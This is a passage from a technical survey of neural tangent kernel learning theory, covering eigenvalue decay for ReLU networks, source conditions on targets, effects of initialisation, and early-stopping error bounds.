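Moderate changes to the distribution change the constants in the eigenvalue decay but not the exponent b. Li and colleagues note that if a new density lies between c and C times the old one everywhere, every new eigenvalue lies between c and C times the corresponding old one. The exponent can change only if the new distribution puts unbounded weight somewhere or leaves parts of the old region empty.

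### From a kink in the kernel to b = (d+1)/d

For inputs on a sphere, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. If the inputs are also spread evenly over the sphere, then by symmetry the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which play the role on a sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle. A harmonic of degree k is a certain polynomial of degree k restricted to the sphere, and harmonics of higher degree oscillate faster. All harmonics of degree k share one eigenvalue, μ_k.

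On the circle the calculation takes two lines. The harmonics of degree k are cos(ka) and sin(ka). Writing g(a) for the kernel at angle a, their eigenvalue is the Fourier coefficient (1/π)∫ g(a) cos(ka) da, taken from 0 to π. Integrating by parts twice gives

μ_k = [(−1)^k g′(π) − g′(0)] / (πk²) + smaller terms.

A kernel that is smooth at identical and at opposite inputs has zero slope at both, and its eigenvalues shrink faster than 1/k². The ReLU kernel has slope −1/(2π) at identical inputs (a = 0), so its graph against the signed angle comes to a point there. This kink produces eigenvalues of order 1/k².

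The kink comes from the jump in a ReLU unit's gradient where the unit switches on or off. For a randomly initialised unit, this boundary separates two inputs at angle a with probability a/π. The similarity of two neighbouring inputs therefore falls in proportion to the distance between them, whereas with a smooth activation it falls in proportion to the squared distance.

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proved the corresponding rule for spheres of any dimension. Let t = 1 − cos(a), which is about a²/2 for small angles. Suppose that near t = 0 the kernel is a polynomial in t plus a term proportional to t^ν, where ν is not an integer. Suppose also that the kernel is smooth elsewhere, except possibly at opposite inputs, where it is no rougher than at t = 0. Then μ_k is of order k^(−(d+2ν)) on the sphere S^d, except when the contributions from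 identical and opposite inputs cancel. A kink proportional to a is proportional to √t, so ν = 1/2 and μ_k is of order k^(−(d+1)).

To turn this into a statement about λ_i, one has to count harmonics. Degree k has C(k+d, k) − C(k+d−2, k−2) of them, where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from p. This is 2 on the circle and 2k + 1 on the ordinary sphere S², and for large k it grows as k^(d−1). All degrees up to k together contain on the order of k^d harmonics, so the i-th eigenvalue belongs to a degree of about i^(1/d), and

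λ_i ∝ (i^(1/d))^(−(d+1)) = i^(−(d+1)/d).

The exponent b is therefore 2 on the circle, 1.5 on S² and 1.1 for d = 10. The same steps give b = 1 + 2ν/d for other kinks.

| Kernel on the uniform sphere S^d | Kink near identical inputs | μ_k | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK of a ReLU network | t^(1/2) | k^(−(d+1)) | 1 + 1/d |
| Laplace kernel | t^(1/2) | k^(−(d+1)) | 1 + 1/d |
| ReLU network, training only the output weights | t^(3/2) | k^(−(d+3)) | 1 + 3/d |
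| Two hidden layers of step units, training only the output weights | t^(1/4) | k^(−(d+1/2)) | 1 + 1/(2d) |
| Network with infinitely differentiable units | none | faster than any power | no finite value |

### Depth and the Laplace kernel

An extra ReLU layer replaces the cosine u of the angle between two inputs with the cosine κ_1(u) of the angle between their hidden representations. For nearby inputs,

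κ_1(1 − t) = 1 − t + (2√2/3π) t^(3/2) + …

To leading order, each layer leaves t unchanged, so a kink of order √t stays of order √t after any number of layers. Bietti and Bach used this to prove that fully connected ReLU networks of every depth have the same b.

Depth changes the constant but not the rate at which the eigenvalues decay. When the kernel is rescaled so that K(x, x) = 1, their recursion gives a coefficient of √t proportional to L − 1, where L counts the hidden layers and the output layer, so the kink in a six-layer network's kernel is five times as steep as in a two-layer network's. Deeper kernels are more sharply peaked and put more weight on high degrees.

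Bietti and Bach also ran kernel regression with the NTKs of networks with two to five layers, training on 50,000 images. Test accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST and fell from 90.65% to 90.50% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing images. This is consistent with depth hardly mattering, although an exponent cannot be estimated from accuracy at a single sample size. The theorem does not settle whether depth helps convolutional networks in the kernel regime. It also depends on the ReLU. With step units, each extra layer replaces t with a term of order √t, so depth makes the kink sharper and b smaller.

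The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), is a standard kernel that long predates the NTK. Like the NTK, it falls in proportion to the distance between neighbouring inputs, so it has the same kink and the same b. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that on the sphere it has the same RKHS as the NTK of a network with one hidden layer and biases. For deeper networks they proved only that the NTK's eigenvalues decay no faster than the Laplace kernel's. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, then proved that the RKHS is the same for deeper networks too. Two kernels with the same RKHS can represent the same functions, with norms that agree up to constant factors, but their predictions can still differ. In Bietti and Bach's image experiments, the Laplace kernel reached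 98.39% on MNIST and 90.38% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly below every NTK they tried.

The equivalence explains why Belkin and co-authors had found that networks and the Laplace kernel need similar numbers of training steps to fit random labels, while the Gaussian kernel needs many more. Gradient descent takes time of order k^(d+1) to learn a harmonic of degree k with either the NTK or the Laplace kernel, but with the Gaussian kernel the time grows exponentially with k.

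Because of this equivalence, the decay exponent cannot explain why a network might generalise better than the Laplace kernel, which has no layers or weights.

### Biases and the missing odd harmonics

For the two-layer kernel without biases, g′(π) = 1/(2π) and g′(0) = −1/(2π), so the two terms in the formula for the circle add up for even k, giving an eigenvalue of about 1/(π²k²), and cancel for odd k. The eigenvalue is exactly zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards, on the circle and on higher-dimensional spheres.

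Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases computes a linear function plus an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x. No choice of weights produces a harmonic of degree 3. If the target is such a harmonic, the excess risk never falls below its starting value, however wide the network is and however many training examples are used. This limitation also applies outside the kernel regime.

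Adding either trainable biases or a second hidden layer restores the missing odd degrees. Geifman and colleagues proved that biases that start at zero do this by adding a term to the kernel, with b = (d+1)/d as before. *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (Ju, Lin and Shroff, 2022) showed that a network with two hidden layers and no biases can learn every polynomial when only its middle layer is trained, a strictly larger set of functions than a two-layer network without biases can learn.

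Ju and colleagues also found that the size of the bias can affect test error in a way that b does not capture. In a two-layer network, the bias can be about as large as a single coordinate of the input, which is a common choice, or about as large as the norm of the whole input. Both versions have the same kink and so the same exponent. In high dimensions, though, the smaller bias raises the test error of the interpolating two-layer model, while the three-layer model is much less sensitive to the choice.

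### Smooth activations

An infinitely differentiable activation, such as tanh, gives a kernel without a kink, and Bietti and Bach's theorem then implies that the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of k. A bound that assumes λ_i ∝ i^(−b) fits such a network poorly, because for any finite b the assumed eigenvalues are too large once i is large enough. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) uses the Taylor coefficients of kernels on the sphere to classify their eigenvalue decay as polynomial, geometric or super-geometric, and derives learning rates for each regime. The ReLU NTK is in the polynomial regime.

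Faster decay can make a rough target harder to fit, because the RKHS then contains only very smooth functions and the target needs large coefficients on eigenfunctions with tiny eigenvalues. In a synthetic test on S³, Bietti and Bach fitted a discontinuous target with several kernels. With a freely chosen penalty, all of them improved at similar rates. When they set a minimum penalty to imitate a limited training budget, the NTK and the Laplace kernel did better at large sample sizes because their eigenvalues decay more slowly. But on MNIST, training only the output weights gave slightly higher accuracy than the full NTK. Bietti and Bach suggest that this task is smooth enough for faster decay to help.

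### Inputs that are not uniform on a sphere

Hardly any real data set is uniform on a sphere. Li and colleagues extended the result to ordinary inputs in R^d for ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and biases in the first and last layers. Their theorem gives λ_i of exact order i^(−(d+1)/d) if the input distribution has a density p that meets two conditions:

- p is Riemann-integrable, which rules out densities that are discontinuous on a set of positive volume.
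- p(x) ≤ C(1 + ‖x‖²)^(−(d+3)/2) for some constant C, so the density is bounded and falls at least as fast as ‖x‖^(−(d+3)) far from the origin.

Gaussian inputs qualify, as does any bounded region with a bounded, Riemann-integrable density. The density may be zero over large parts of the space.

The proof reduces the problem to one on the sphere. It appends a 1 to each input, which accounts for the bias, and divides the extended input by its length. This maps R^d onto the upper half of S^d. The kernel becomes a function of the angle between the mapped inputs, multiplied by the lengths of the two extended inputs, plus a constant. The proof then moves the lengths from the kernel into the distribution. The lengths and the change in volume under the map together multiply the density by (1 + ‖x‖²)^((d+3)/2), so the tail condition is exactly what keeps the new density bounded. The additive constant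 affects only one direction and does not change b.

The kernel's eigenvalues are known on the whole sphere, but the distribution occupies only part of it. Comparing densities gives an upper bound on the new eigenvalues but only a lower bound of zero, because the new density is zero on the lower half of the sphere. Li and colleagues obtain a useful lower bound from their main technical result, which is that restricting such a kernel to part of the sphere changes its eigenvalues by at most constant factors, provided that the original eigenvalues decay regularly. Roughly, this is because fast oscillations fit into any patch, and the number that fit is proportional to the patch's size.

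In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) proved the same decay for networks with one hidden layer and biases in both layers. They needed it for problems in which one regression depends on the solution of another, but the lemma also holds outside that setting. It requires bounded inputs and a bounded density that stays above some positive constant on at least one ball. On a bounded region, this is weaker than Li and colleagues' condition, because a Riemann-integrable density always has such a ball.

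They prove the lower bound differently, by showing that the RKHS of this NTK on a ball is a Sobolev space, here the space of functions with (d+1)/2 square-integrable derivatives. The eigenvalues for Sobolev spaces are known. The missing odd harmonics don't matter here because the mapped inputs all lie in the upper half of the sphere, so one can extend any function of them to an even function by copying its values to the opposite points.

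### When the conditions fail

El Khoury and colleagues say that their assumption excludes discrete inputs, inputs concentrated on a lower-dimensional set, and inputs whose density goes to infinity somewhere. These cases affect b in different ways.

If the inputs take only N distinct values, the operator T has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so no single decay exponent describes all its eigenvalues. This limit matters for a table with ten yes-or-no features, which allows only 1,024 different inputs. Digital images are also discrete, but there are so many possible images that the limit doesn't affect any eigenvalue one could estimate.

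For data on a lower-dimensional surface, b depends on the surface's dimension. Inputs on the unit sphere in R³ have b = 1.5, whereas inputs that fill a region of R³ have b = 4/3. The Sobolev description suggests the same rule for other smooth surfaces. Restricting functions on R^p to a surface of dimension m removes (p − m)/2 of their (p+1)/2 derivatives, leaving (m+1)/2, which corresponds to b = (m+1)/m. If images with 3,072 pixel values lay on a smooth surface of dimension 20, b would be 1.05 instead of 1.0003. Real data lie near a surface at best, so the leading eigenvalues should decay at a rate set by the surface's dimension, and much later ones at a rate set by the dimension of the surrounding space.

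The lemma's upper bound requires a bounded density, so the lemma does not cover densities with infinite peaks, such as that of the arcsine distribution on [0, 1]. The value of b could still be the same for these densities, but showing this would require a separate proof.

### Why the exponent is out of reach in high dimensions

The formula b = (d+1)/d holds in the limit of large i. How large i has to be depends on d, and for inputs the size of a small colour image, it has to be discouragingly large.

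CIFAR10 images have 3,072 values each. Isotropic inputs of that size, spread evenly over the unit sphere in R^3072, have d = 3,071. There is 1 harmonic of degree 0, and there are 3,072 of degree 1 and 4,720,127 of degree 2. A data set of 50,000 inputs has more examples than there are harmonics of degrees 0 and 1, but only about 1% as many as there are harmonics of degree 2. The growth rate k^(d−1) used to derive b becomes accurate only when the degree k is well above d, and degree 3,071 alone has more than 10^1,800 harmonics.

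In this range the spectrum does not resemble a power law. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, the leading eigenvalues follow from the Taylor series u/4 + u²/(2π) + …, where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. In such a high dimension, nearly all of the u term contributes to the degree-1 harmonics and nearly all of the u² term to the degree-2 harmonics. Each degree's total is divided equally among its harmonics.

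| Degree | Number of harmonics | Approximate eigenvalue of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 8.1 × 10^(−5) |
| 0 | 1 | 5.2 × 10^(−5) |
| 2 | 4,720,127 | 3.4 × 10^(−8) |

The list of eigenvalues is flat for 3,072 entries, drops by a factor of about 2,400 within two steps, and is flat again for the next 4.7 million. A power law with b = 1.0003 would fall by a factor of about 3,000 over the first flat stretch, where the true eigenvalues are constant.

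Even if this value of b is correct, it would be of little use. For a target with s = 1, the rate n^(−b/(b+1)) is n^(−0.5001), which is almost the same as the n^(−1/2) rate obtained without any assumption on eigenvalue decay.

Photographs are far from isotropic, with a few directions carrying most of the variance, so the kernel's eigenvalues decline gradually instead of in steps. A formula based on Hermite polynomials can predict them from the covariance of the images. The decline over the first few thousand eigenvalues therefore mostly reflects that covariance and contains little information about the ReLU kink.

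### Estimating the spectrum from data

When no theorem applies, the usual way to estimate the eigenvalues is to compute the kernel matrix (or Gram matrix) of n inputs and divide its eigenvalues by n. For a fixed i, the i-th estimate converges to λ_i as n grows. For any n, the leading estimates are the most reliable, and those in the tail are biased.

The direction of the bias depends on the dimension. For the two-layer ReLU kernel and n = 1,000 random points on a circle, the true 1,000th eigenvalue is about 10^(−7). The closest two points are typically about 2π/n² apart, so the near-duplicate argument in the previous section caps the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix at about 10^(−6). Dividing by n gives 10^(−9), so the estimate of the 1,000th eigenvalue is at least a hundred times too small. A fit that includes the end of the list would therefore make the decay look too fast.

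In high dimensions the estimates in the tail are too large. The n estimates must add up to the average of K(x, x), which is also the sum of all the infinitely many true eigenvalues, so they include the contribution of every eigenvalue beyond the n-th. For 50,000 of the isotropic inputs above, degrees 2 and higher account for about half of the total of 1/2. This produces a long run of nearly equal estimates at about 0.25/50,000, or 5 × 10^(−6), roughly 150 times the true degree-2 eigenvalue. The true degree-1 eigenvalues are all equal, but by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, sampling noise spreads their estimates over a factor of more than two, so they appear to decline gently on a plot.

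Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes adds an error of its own, even when the eigenvalues are exact. For the two-layer kernel on the circle, the eigenvalue for even k is

μ_k = (1/(2π²)) · [1/(k+1)² + 1/(k−1)²],

which approaches a slope of −2. Between k = 2 and k = 4, however, the slope is −2.88. It is −2.21 between 4 and 8, and −2.05 between 8 and 16. Someone who had only the first few degrees would put b near 2.9 and, for s = 1, predict an error of n^(−0.74) instead of n^(−0.67).

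Geifman and colleagues plotted the spectra of a six-layer NTK and the Laplace kernel and reported slopes of −1.94 on the circle and −2.75 on S², where the theory gives −2 and −3. On S² there are about k² harmonics up to degree k, so the fitted slope corresponds to b = 1.375 instead of 1.5. Solving b = (d+1)/d for d would then suggest an input dimension of 2.7 instead of 2. This is a favourable case, with only two dimensions, a uniform distribution and a known answer. They also estimated the spectra on Abalone, a small dataset of shellfish measurements, where the two kernels again had similar spectra but the true exponent is unknown.

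A fitted b is more credible if the fit uses only eigenvalues that barely change when the spectrum is computed at 2n inputs instead of n. The slope should also stay the same when fitted separately over each doubling of i. If it keeps changing, no single b describes the range, and it is safer to compute the effective dimension, the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + μ), directly from the estimated eigenvalues at the values of μ that matter for the given n. Otherwise, an error in b would carry over into the predicted rate and into any conclusion about how much harm noisy labels do.

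## Measuring how smooth the target is relative to the kernel

Eigenvalue decay depends on the kernel and the inputs, but not on the labels. The labels enter a kernel bound through the source exponent s, which compares the size of the target's components with the eigenvalues. For inputs with as many dimensions as a small colour image, the predicted learning rate depends almost entirely on s, and the common choice s = 1 is a very strong assumption.

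### The source condition

For a target f⋆ = Σ c_i e_i, the source condition from the first section requires that

Σ c_i²/λ_i^s ≤ R²

for some finite R. The sum is just the mean square of the target at s = 0 and its squared norm in H at s = 1, and a larger s is a stricter requirement. Zhou and colleagues write the same condition with a power β of the integral operator T, and their β is s/2.

If λ_i ∝ i^(−b) and c_i² ∝ i^(−a), the sum is finite exactly when s < (a − 1)/b. The ReLU NTK with biases has b = 2 on the circle. A square wave, which jumps between −1 and 1, has c_i² ∝ i^(−2), so the sum is finite for s < 1/2 and the wave lies outside H. A triangle wave has corners but no jumps, and its c_i² ∝ i^(−4), so the sum is finite for s < 3/2 and the wave lies inside H.

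A target with s below 1 has infinite norm. Kernel regression can still approximate it, but only with functions whose norms grow without limit. Above s = 1, smoother targets are learned faster, because the rate n^(−sb/(sb+1)), which the next section derives, approaches n^(−1) as s grows. For bounded inputs and s ≥ 1, Li and colleagues also proved that the largest squared error over all inputs falls as n^(−(s−1)(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)). This exponent is zero at s = 1, so membership in H gives a rate for the average error but none for the worst case.

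Some methods cannot use all of this smoothness. The rate for kernel regression with a squared-norm penalty stops improving once s reaches 2, a saturation effect that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*. Kernel gradient flow does not saturate.

### Counting derivatives

For the ReLU NTK one can express s as a number of derivatives. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere S^d. The eigenvalue for harmonics of degree k is of order k^(−(d+1)), so dividing a squared component by it multiplies the component by about k^(d+1). Taking r derivatives multiplies a harmonic of degree k by about k^r, and its square by k^(2r). The two agree when r = (d+1)/2, so H is the Sobolev space of that order, as it is for inputs that fill a ball. A target with r square-integrable derivatives therefore has

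s = 2r/(d+1).

The order r need not be a whole number, since the same weighting of harmonics defines fractional derivatives.

This requirement is not specific to ReLU networks. A Sobolev space is an RKHS only if its order exceeds d/2, so the NTK's space is within half a derivative of the weakest possible requirement. Multiplying s by b = (d+1)/d gives sb = 2r/d, so the rate becomes n^(−2r/(2r+d)), which does not depend on the order of the kernel's own space. For instance, training only the output weights gives a kernel with faster eigenvalue decay, but s is proportionally smaller for the same target, so the rate is unchanged.

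### The case of 3,072 dimensions

If CIFAR10 images filled a region of R^3072, a target would need (3,072 + 1)/2, or about 1,537, square-integrable derivatives to belong to H. A target of Sobolev order 1 is roughly a Lipschitz function, one whose output changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. Such a target has s = 2/3,073, or about 0.00065, and its rate is n^(−2/(d+2)) = n^(−1/1537). Halving the error takes 2^1537 times as much data, a number with 463 digits. Zhou and colleagues list a rate of the same form from an earlier analysis of two-layer ReLU networks with Lipschitz targets.

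| Derivatives of the target | s | Rate exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00065 | 0.00065 | 2^1537 times |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 3 × 10^46 times |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 84,000 times |
| 1,536.5 | 1 | 0.5001 | 4 times |
| 3,073 | 2 | 0.667 | 2.8 times |

Every row has the same kernel, inputs and decay exponent b = 1.0003, so the difference between 4 and 2^1537 comes entirely from the assumption about the target. Achieving a rate of n^(−1/2) in every dimension requires the target to have more derivatives as d increases. Such a rate therefore does not show that the kernel has overcome the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the data needed as d increases.

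These rates describe the hardest target in each class. A linear function, for example, is Lipschitz, but on isotropic inputs the kernel can learn it from a number of examples comparable to the dimension. A large s does not guarantee easy learning, because R can be very large. On the sphere, a degree-2 harmonic satisfies the source condition for every s, but with the two-layer eigenvalues from the previous section, such a harmonic with mean square 1 has a squared norm of 1/(3.4 × 10^(−8)), or about 30 million. Fifty thousand examples are far too few to learn an arbitrary combination of the 4.7 million harmonics of this degree. An analysis that assumes a value of s should also give a value for R.

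### Targets outside H

At each input x, the absolute value of a function in H is at most its norm times the square root of K(x, x), so the function is bounded if the kernel is. A function outside H may take very large values on rare inputs, which a sample of n examples can easily miss or over-represent. Proofs that cover s < 1 therefore add conditions to keep averages over the sample close to averages over the distribution.

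Li and colleagues assume that the target is bounded, which directly rules out such rare large values. They also require s > 1/(d+1). Zhou and colleagues require 2β + γ > 1, which is s > 1 − 1/b in the present notation. For b = (d+1)/d, this is the same condition, s > 1/(d+1).

The lower limit on s comes from the training time. A rougher target has more of its mass on modes with small eigenvalues, so gradient descent has to run longer, for a time of about n^(1/(s+1/b)). By time t, gradient descent has fitted the modes with eigenvalues above roughly 1/t. Without further information about the eigenfunctions, the proof can only show that the sample represents modes with eigenvalues above about 1/n. The training time must therefore stay below n, which requires s + 1/b > 1.

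The embedding index supplies the missing information about the eigenfunctions. It is the infimum of the α for which the sum of λ_i^α e_i(x)² is bounded over all inputs x. For any bounded kernel, α = 1 works because the sum is then K(x, x). If the eigenvalues decay with exponent b, the index is at least 1/b, because for any smaller α the average of the sum over x is infinite. If the index equals 1/b, no small group of inputs dominates the slow modes, and the sample represents eigenvalues reliably down to almost n^(−b) instead of n^(−1). Training time can then exceed n, and the theorem covers every s > 0.

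Li and colleagues could use this argument for uniform inputs on the sphere and conjectured that it holds more generally. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the index of the ReLU NTK is d/(d+1) = 1/b for any density between two positive constants on a bounded region with a smooth boundary. For d = 3,072, this lowers the threshold on s only from 0.0003 to 0, but the change still matters because s > 1/(d+1) means more than half a derivative, and a function with a jump has slightly less than half.

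### The starting function as part of the target

The results so far assume that the untrained network outputs zero. A network with ordinary random weights starts at a random function f_0 instead. Kernel gradient flow depends only on the remaining errors, so f_t − f_0 evolves exactly like a flow that starts at zero with labels y_i − f_0(x_i). The excess risk is therefore the same as if the network had started at zero and the target were f⋆ − f_0.

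The starting function f_0 is rough. For a very wide ReLU network, it is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance is the kernel obtained by training only the output weights. On the sphere, this kernel has the same eigenfunctions as the NTK, and the component of f_0 on mode i has variance proportional to i^(−(d+3)/d). The sum over i of these variances divided by λ_i^s is finite only for s < 3/(d+1). This means f_0 has slightly less than one and a half derivatives, and so does f⋆ − f_0, even if f⋆ is smoother.

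For uniform inputs on the sphere, noisy labels and a target with s > 3/(d+1), Chen, Li and Lin proved that the excess risk is at least of order n^(−3/(d+3)), for any stopping time that increases without limit as n grows. They also proved an upper bound with almost the same exponent. At d = 3,072 the rate is n^(−1/1025).

In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer of 20n units were trained on n samples of the target (Σ x_j)², with inputs of 5 and 10 dimensions. The lowest test error reached during training fell faster with n when the network started at zero. The range of n was narrow because larger samples required wider networks.

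The lower bound applies for large n, and at practical sample sizes the added error depends on the size of f_0. For a network with one hidden layer and isotropic inputs in 3,072 dimensions, the covariance of f_0 is 1/π + u/2 + u²/(2π) + …, where u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. About 32% of the variance of f_0 is constant, 50% is linear and 18% has degree 2 or higher. With 50,000 examples, training can largely remove the constant and linear parts but almost none of the rest. In Chen, Li and Lin's parameterisation f_0 has variance 1, so the remaining part would add about 0.18 to the excess risk, which is substantial for labels of ±1. An initial output a tenth as large would add only 0.0018.

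The usual remedy is mirrored initialisation, which subtracts one copy of the network from an identical one, as in Li and colleagues' proof. Dividing the difference by √2 gives the same NTK as a single copy. Zhou and colleagues note that they could drop their pairing of units by adding an error term for the initial output, but the lower bound shows that this term can dominate the rate. A theorem proved for mirrored initialisation therefore does not automatically apply to a network with ordinary random weights.

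Chen, Li and Lin argue more broadly that NTK theory cannot fully explain why networks with ordinary initialisation generalise well on high-dimensional data. Their argument relies on estimates of s for real images, which are hard to obtain.

### Estimating s from labels

An estimate starts from the n-by-n kernel matrix of the inputs.

1. Compute its unit eigenvectors u_i, ordered from the largest eigenvalue.
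2. Project the labels: c_i = u_i·y/√n. The squares c_i² add up to the mean squared label. With several classes, do this for each class indicator and add the squares.
3. Plot C(i), the share of the total that lies in the first i modes.
4. Plot 1 − C(i) on logarithmic axes. If both power laws hold, its slope is −sb, and dividing by b, estimated as in the previous section, gives s.
5. Check that the slope is stable at 2n inputs, as for b.

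The rate exponent sb/(sb+1) depends only on the product sb, so one can predict the rate directly from the slope and avoid the error in b.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, call C(i) the cumulative power. They show that, for two noise-free targets with the same inputs and kernel, the one with the higher curve throughout has lower error relative to its total power at every sample size. This comparison needs no power law. In their experiments with a two-layer NTK on MNIST, the eigenvalues were nearly the same for images of 0 and 1 as for images of 8 and 9. The cumulative power rose faster for 0 against 1, which also needed fewer examples. Comparing two kernels on one target is harder, because the eigenvalues differ as well.

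Chen, Li and Lin applied the power-law fit to 3,000 images from each of three data sets, using the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They reported s = 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.09 for CIFAR-10. All three values are far above 3/(d+1), which is 0.004 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (d = 784) and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). Chen, Li and Lin concluded that the targets are much smoother than the starting function, so ordinary initialisation should ruin performance if the theory were accurate.

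The fit has a flaw that makes these values unreliable. It uses indices up to 2,700 out of 3,000, and 1 − C(i) has to reach zero at i = 3,000 whatever the labels are. For random labels, which have no smoothness, 1 − C(i) is on average 1 − i/n. A straight line fitted to that curve on log-log axes, up to i = 2,700, has a slope of about −0.44 if every index counts equally and about −0.10 if the points are evenly spaced in log i. This artefact alone could produce a value as large as the one for CIFAR-10. Repeating the fit with shuffled labels would show how much the artefact contributes to each estimate.

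The comparison with 3/(d+1) is also uneven, because that value holds for the starting function f_0 at very high degrees and for inputs that fill the space, whereas the fits cover the first few thousand modes of real images. Estimating s for f_0 on the same images with the same procedure would be a fairer test.

Label noise causes a similar problem. Noise of variance σ² adds about σ²/n to every c_i², so the tail of the plot eventually contains mostly noise. The fit should stop well before that point.

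We cannot tell from a finite data set whether a target lies in H, because some function in H fits any labels when the kernel matrix is invertible. The growth of yᵀK⁻¹y, the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, is still a useful indication. Without noise, as n increases, it levels off at or below the target's squared norm if the target is in H, and otherwise grows without limit. The bound of Arora and colleagues from the first section falls as n^(−1/2) only if yᵀK⁻¹y levels off.

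### Class labels

If the labels are +1 and −1, the target f⋆(x) is the probability of the first class minus that of the second. It can be smooth where the classes blend gradually into each other. If every image has a definite class, the target takes only the values 1 and −1 and jumps at the class boundary. When that boundary is smooth, the target has slightly less than half a derivative in any dimension, so s is at most 1/(d+1). For d = 3,072 the rate is about n^(−1/3073), which falls much more slowly than the error of real classifiers as n grows.

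The calculation may use the wrong dimension. If the images lie on a smooth surface of dimension 20, H requires only 10.5 derivatives along the surface. A Lipschitz target then has s = 0.095 and a rate of n^(−1/11), so halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data. For a target with five derivatives, the rate would be n^(−1/3), and halving the error would take 8 times as much data. Canatar and colleagues cite evidence that structure in the data lets kernel methods do better than the number of input values suggests. A fixed kernel does not gain in the same way when the inputs fill the whole space and the target depends on only a few directions.

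The jump may also lie where there are no data. Only the target's values on actual inputs affect the excess risk, so if an empty gap separates the classes, a smooth transition inside the gap can replace the jump. The smoothed target then satisfies the source condition for every s. Zhou and colleagues note that most earlier generalisation results for deep networks trained by gradient descent assumed such separated classes and bounded the classification error. This error is often much smaller than the squared error, because it depends only on the sign of the prediction, so a prediction of 0.2 for a label of 1 counts as correct.

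A gap helps only if it is wide enough for the dimension. Compressing a transition into a fraction g of the data's width multiplies its k-th derivative by g^(−k), so the norm in H can grow roughly as g^(−(d+1)/2). If the gap is half as wide as the data, that factor is about 1,450 for d = 20 and about 2^1537 for d = 3,072.

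## Deriving an error bound and computing its value

A short calculation shows that the excess risk of an early-stopped kernel method falls at the rate n^(−sb/(sb+1)), where n is the number of training examples, b is the decay exponent and s is the source exponent. The network theorems leave constants unspecified, so they do not give the bound's value at a given n. The bound of Arora and colleagues has an explicit main term that one can compute from the training data, but the bound is below the trivial value only if the labels lie almost entirely along leading eigenvectors and very few labels are wrong.

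### Bias, variance and the stopping time

Start kernel gradient flow at zero and stop it at time t. With unlimited data, a part exp(−tλ_i)c_i of the target's i-th component is still missing, so the squared bias is the sum of exp(−2tλ_i)c_i². To use the source condition Σ c_i²/λ_i^s ≤ R², write each term as

[λ_i^s exp(−2tλ_i)] · [c_i²/λ_i^s].

The first bracket is largest when λ_i = s/(2t), where it equals (s/(2et))^s. The second brackets sum to at most R². The squared bias is therefore at most R²(s/(2et))^s, which is of order t^(−s).

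Eigenvalue decay has played no part so far. It enters through the label noise. If the noise has variance σ², then n examples determine a single component of the target with a variance of about σ²/n. By time t, training has absorbed a fraction 1 − exp(−tλ_i) of that noise, which gives a total variance of about

(σ²/n) Σ (1 − exp(−tλ_i))².

A term of this sum is near 1 if λ_i is well above 1/t and near 0 if it is well below, so the sum roughly counts the modes that training has fitted. Up to a constant factor, it equals the effective dimension

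N(μ) = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + μ), with μ = 1/t.

When λ_i = i^(−b), the eigenvalues above 1/t are those with i < t^(1/b), and the effective dimension N(1/t) grows as t^(1/b). For b = 2 and t = 10,000, about 100 eigenvalues are above 1/t and the effective dimension is about 157. If the decay is unknown, the inequality λ_i/(λ_i + μ) ≤ λ_i/μ with μ = 1/t still gives N(1/t) ≤ t Σ λ_i. This bound is linear in t, which corresponds to the capacity-independent case b = 1.

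The excess risk is then of order t^(−s) + t^(1/b)/n. Longer training lowers the first term and raises the second. They are equal at

t = n^(b/(sb+1)), where both are n^(−sb/(sb+1)).

On the circle, the ReLU kernel has b = 2. The following values are for s = 1 and n = 1,000, with all constants set to 1.

| Stopping time t | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
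| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

With eight times as much data, the best stopping time is four times as long, training fits twice as many modes, and the error falls to a quarter.

This calculation treats the eigenfunctions as if they stayed orthogonal on the sample. On n random inputs they mix slightly, and a proof has to bound the effect. For kernel gradient descent with T steps of size η, so that t = ηT, Zhou and colleagues bound the excess risk by a constant times

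t^(−s) + [t^(1/b)/n + t^(1−s)/n + t/n²] · log⁴(T/δ),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The two new terms are t/n times the squared bias and t/n times 1/n, so they change the rate by at most logarithmic factors as long as t stays below n.

For kernel gradient flow, the survey by Li and colleagues gives the exact order of the excess risk, rather than only an upper bound whose order could be far too large. If the source exponent is exactly s and the embedding index is 1/b, the excess risk at any time t = n^θ with 0 < θ < b is of exact order t^(−s) + t^(1/b)/n. *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay* (2024) gives sharper formulas, whose ratio to the true error tends to 1.

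### What minimax optimality proves

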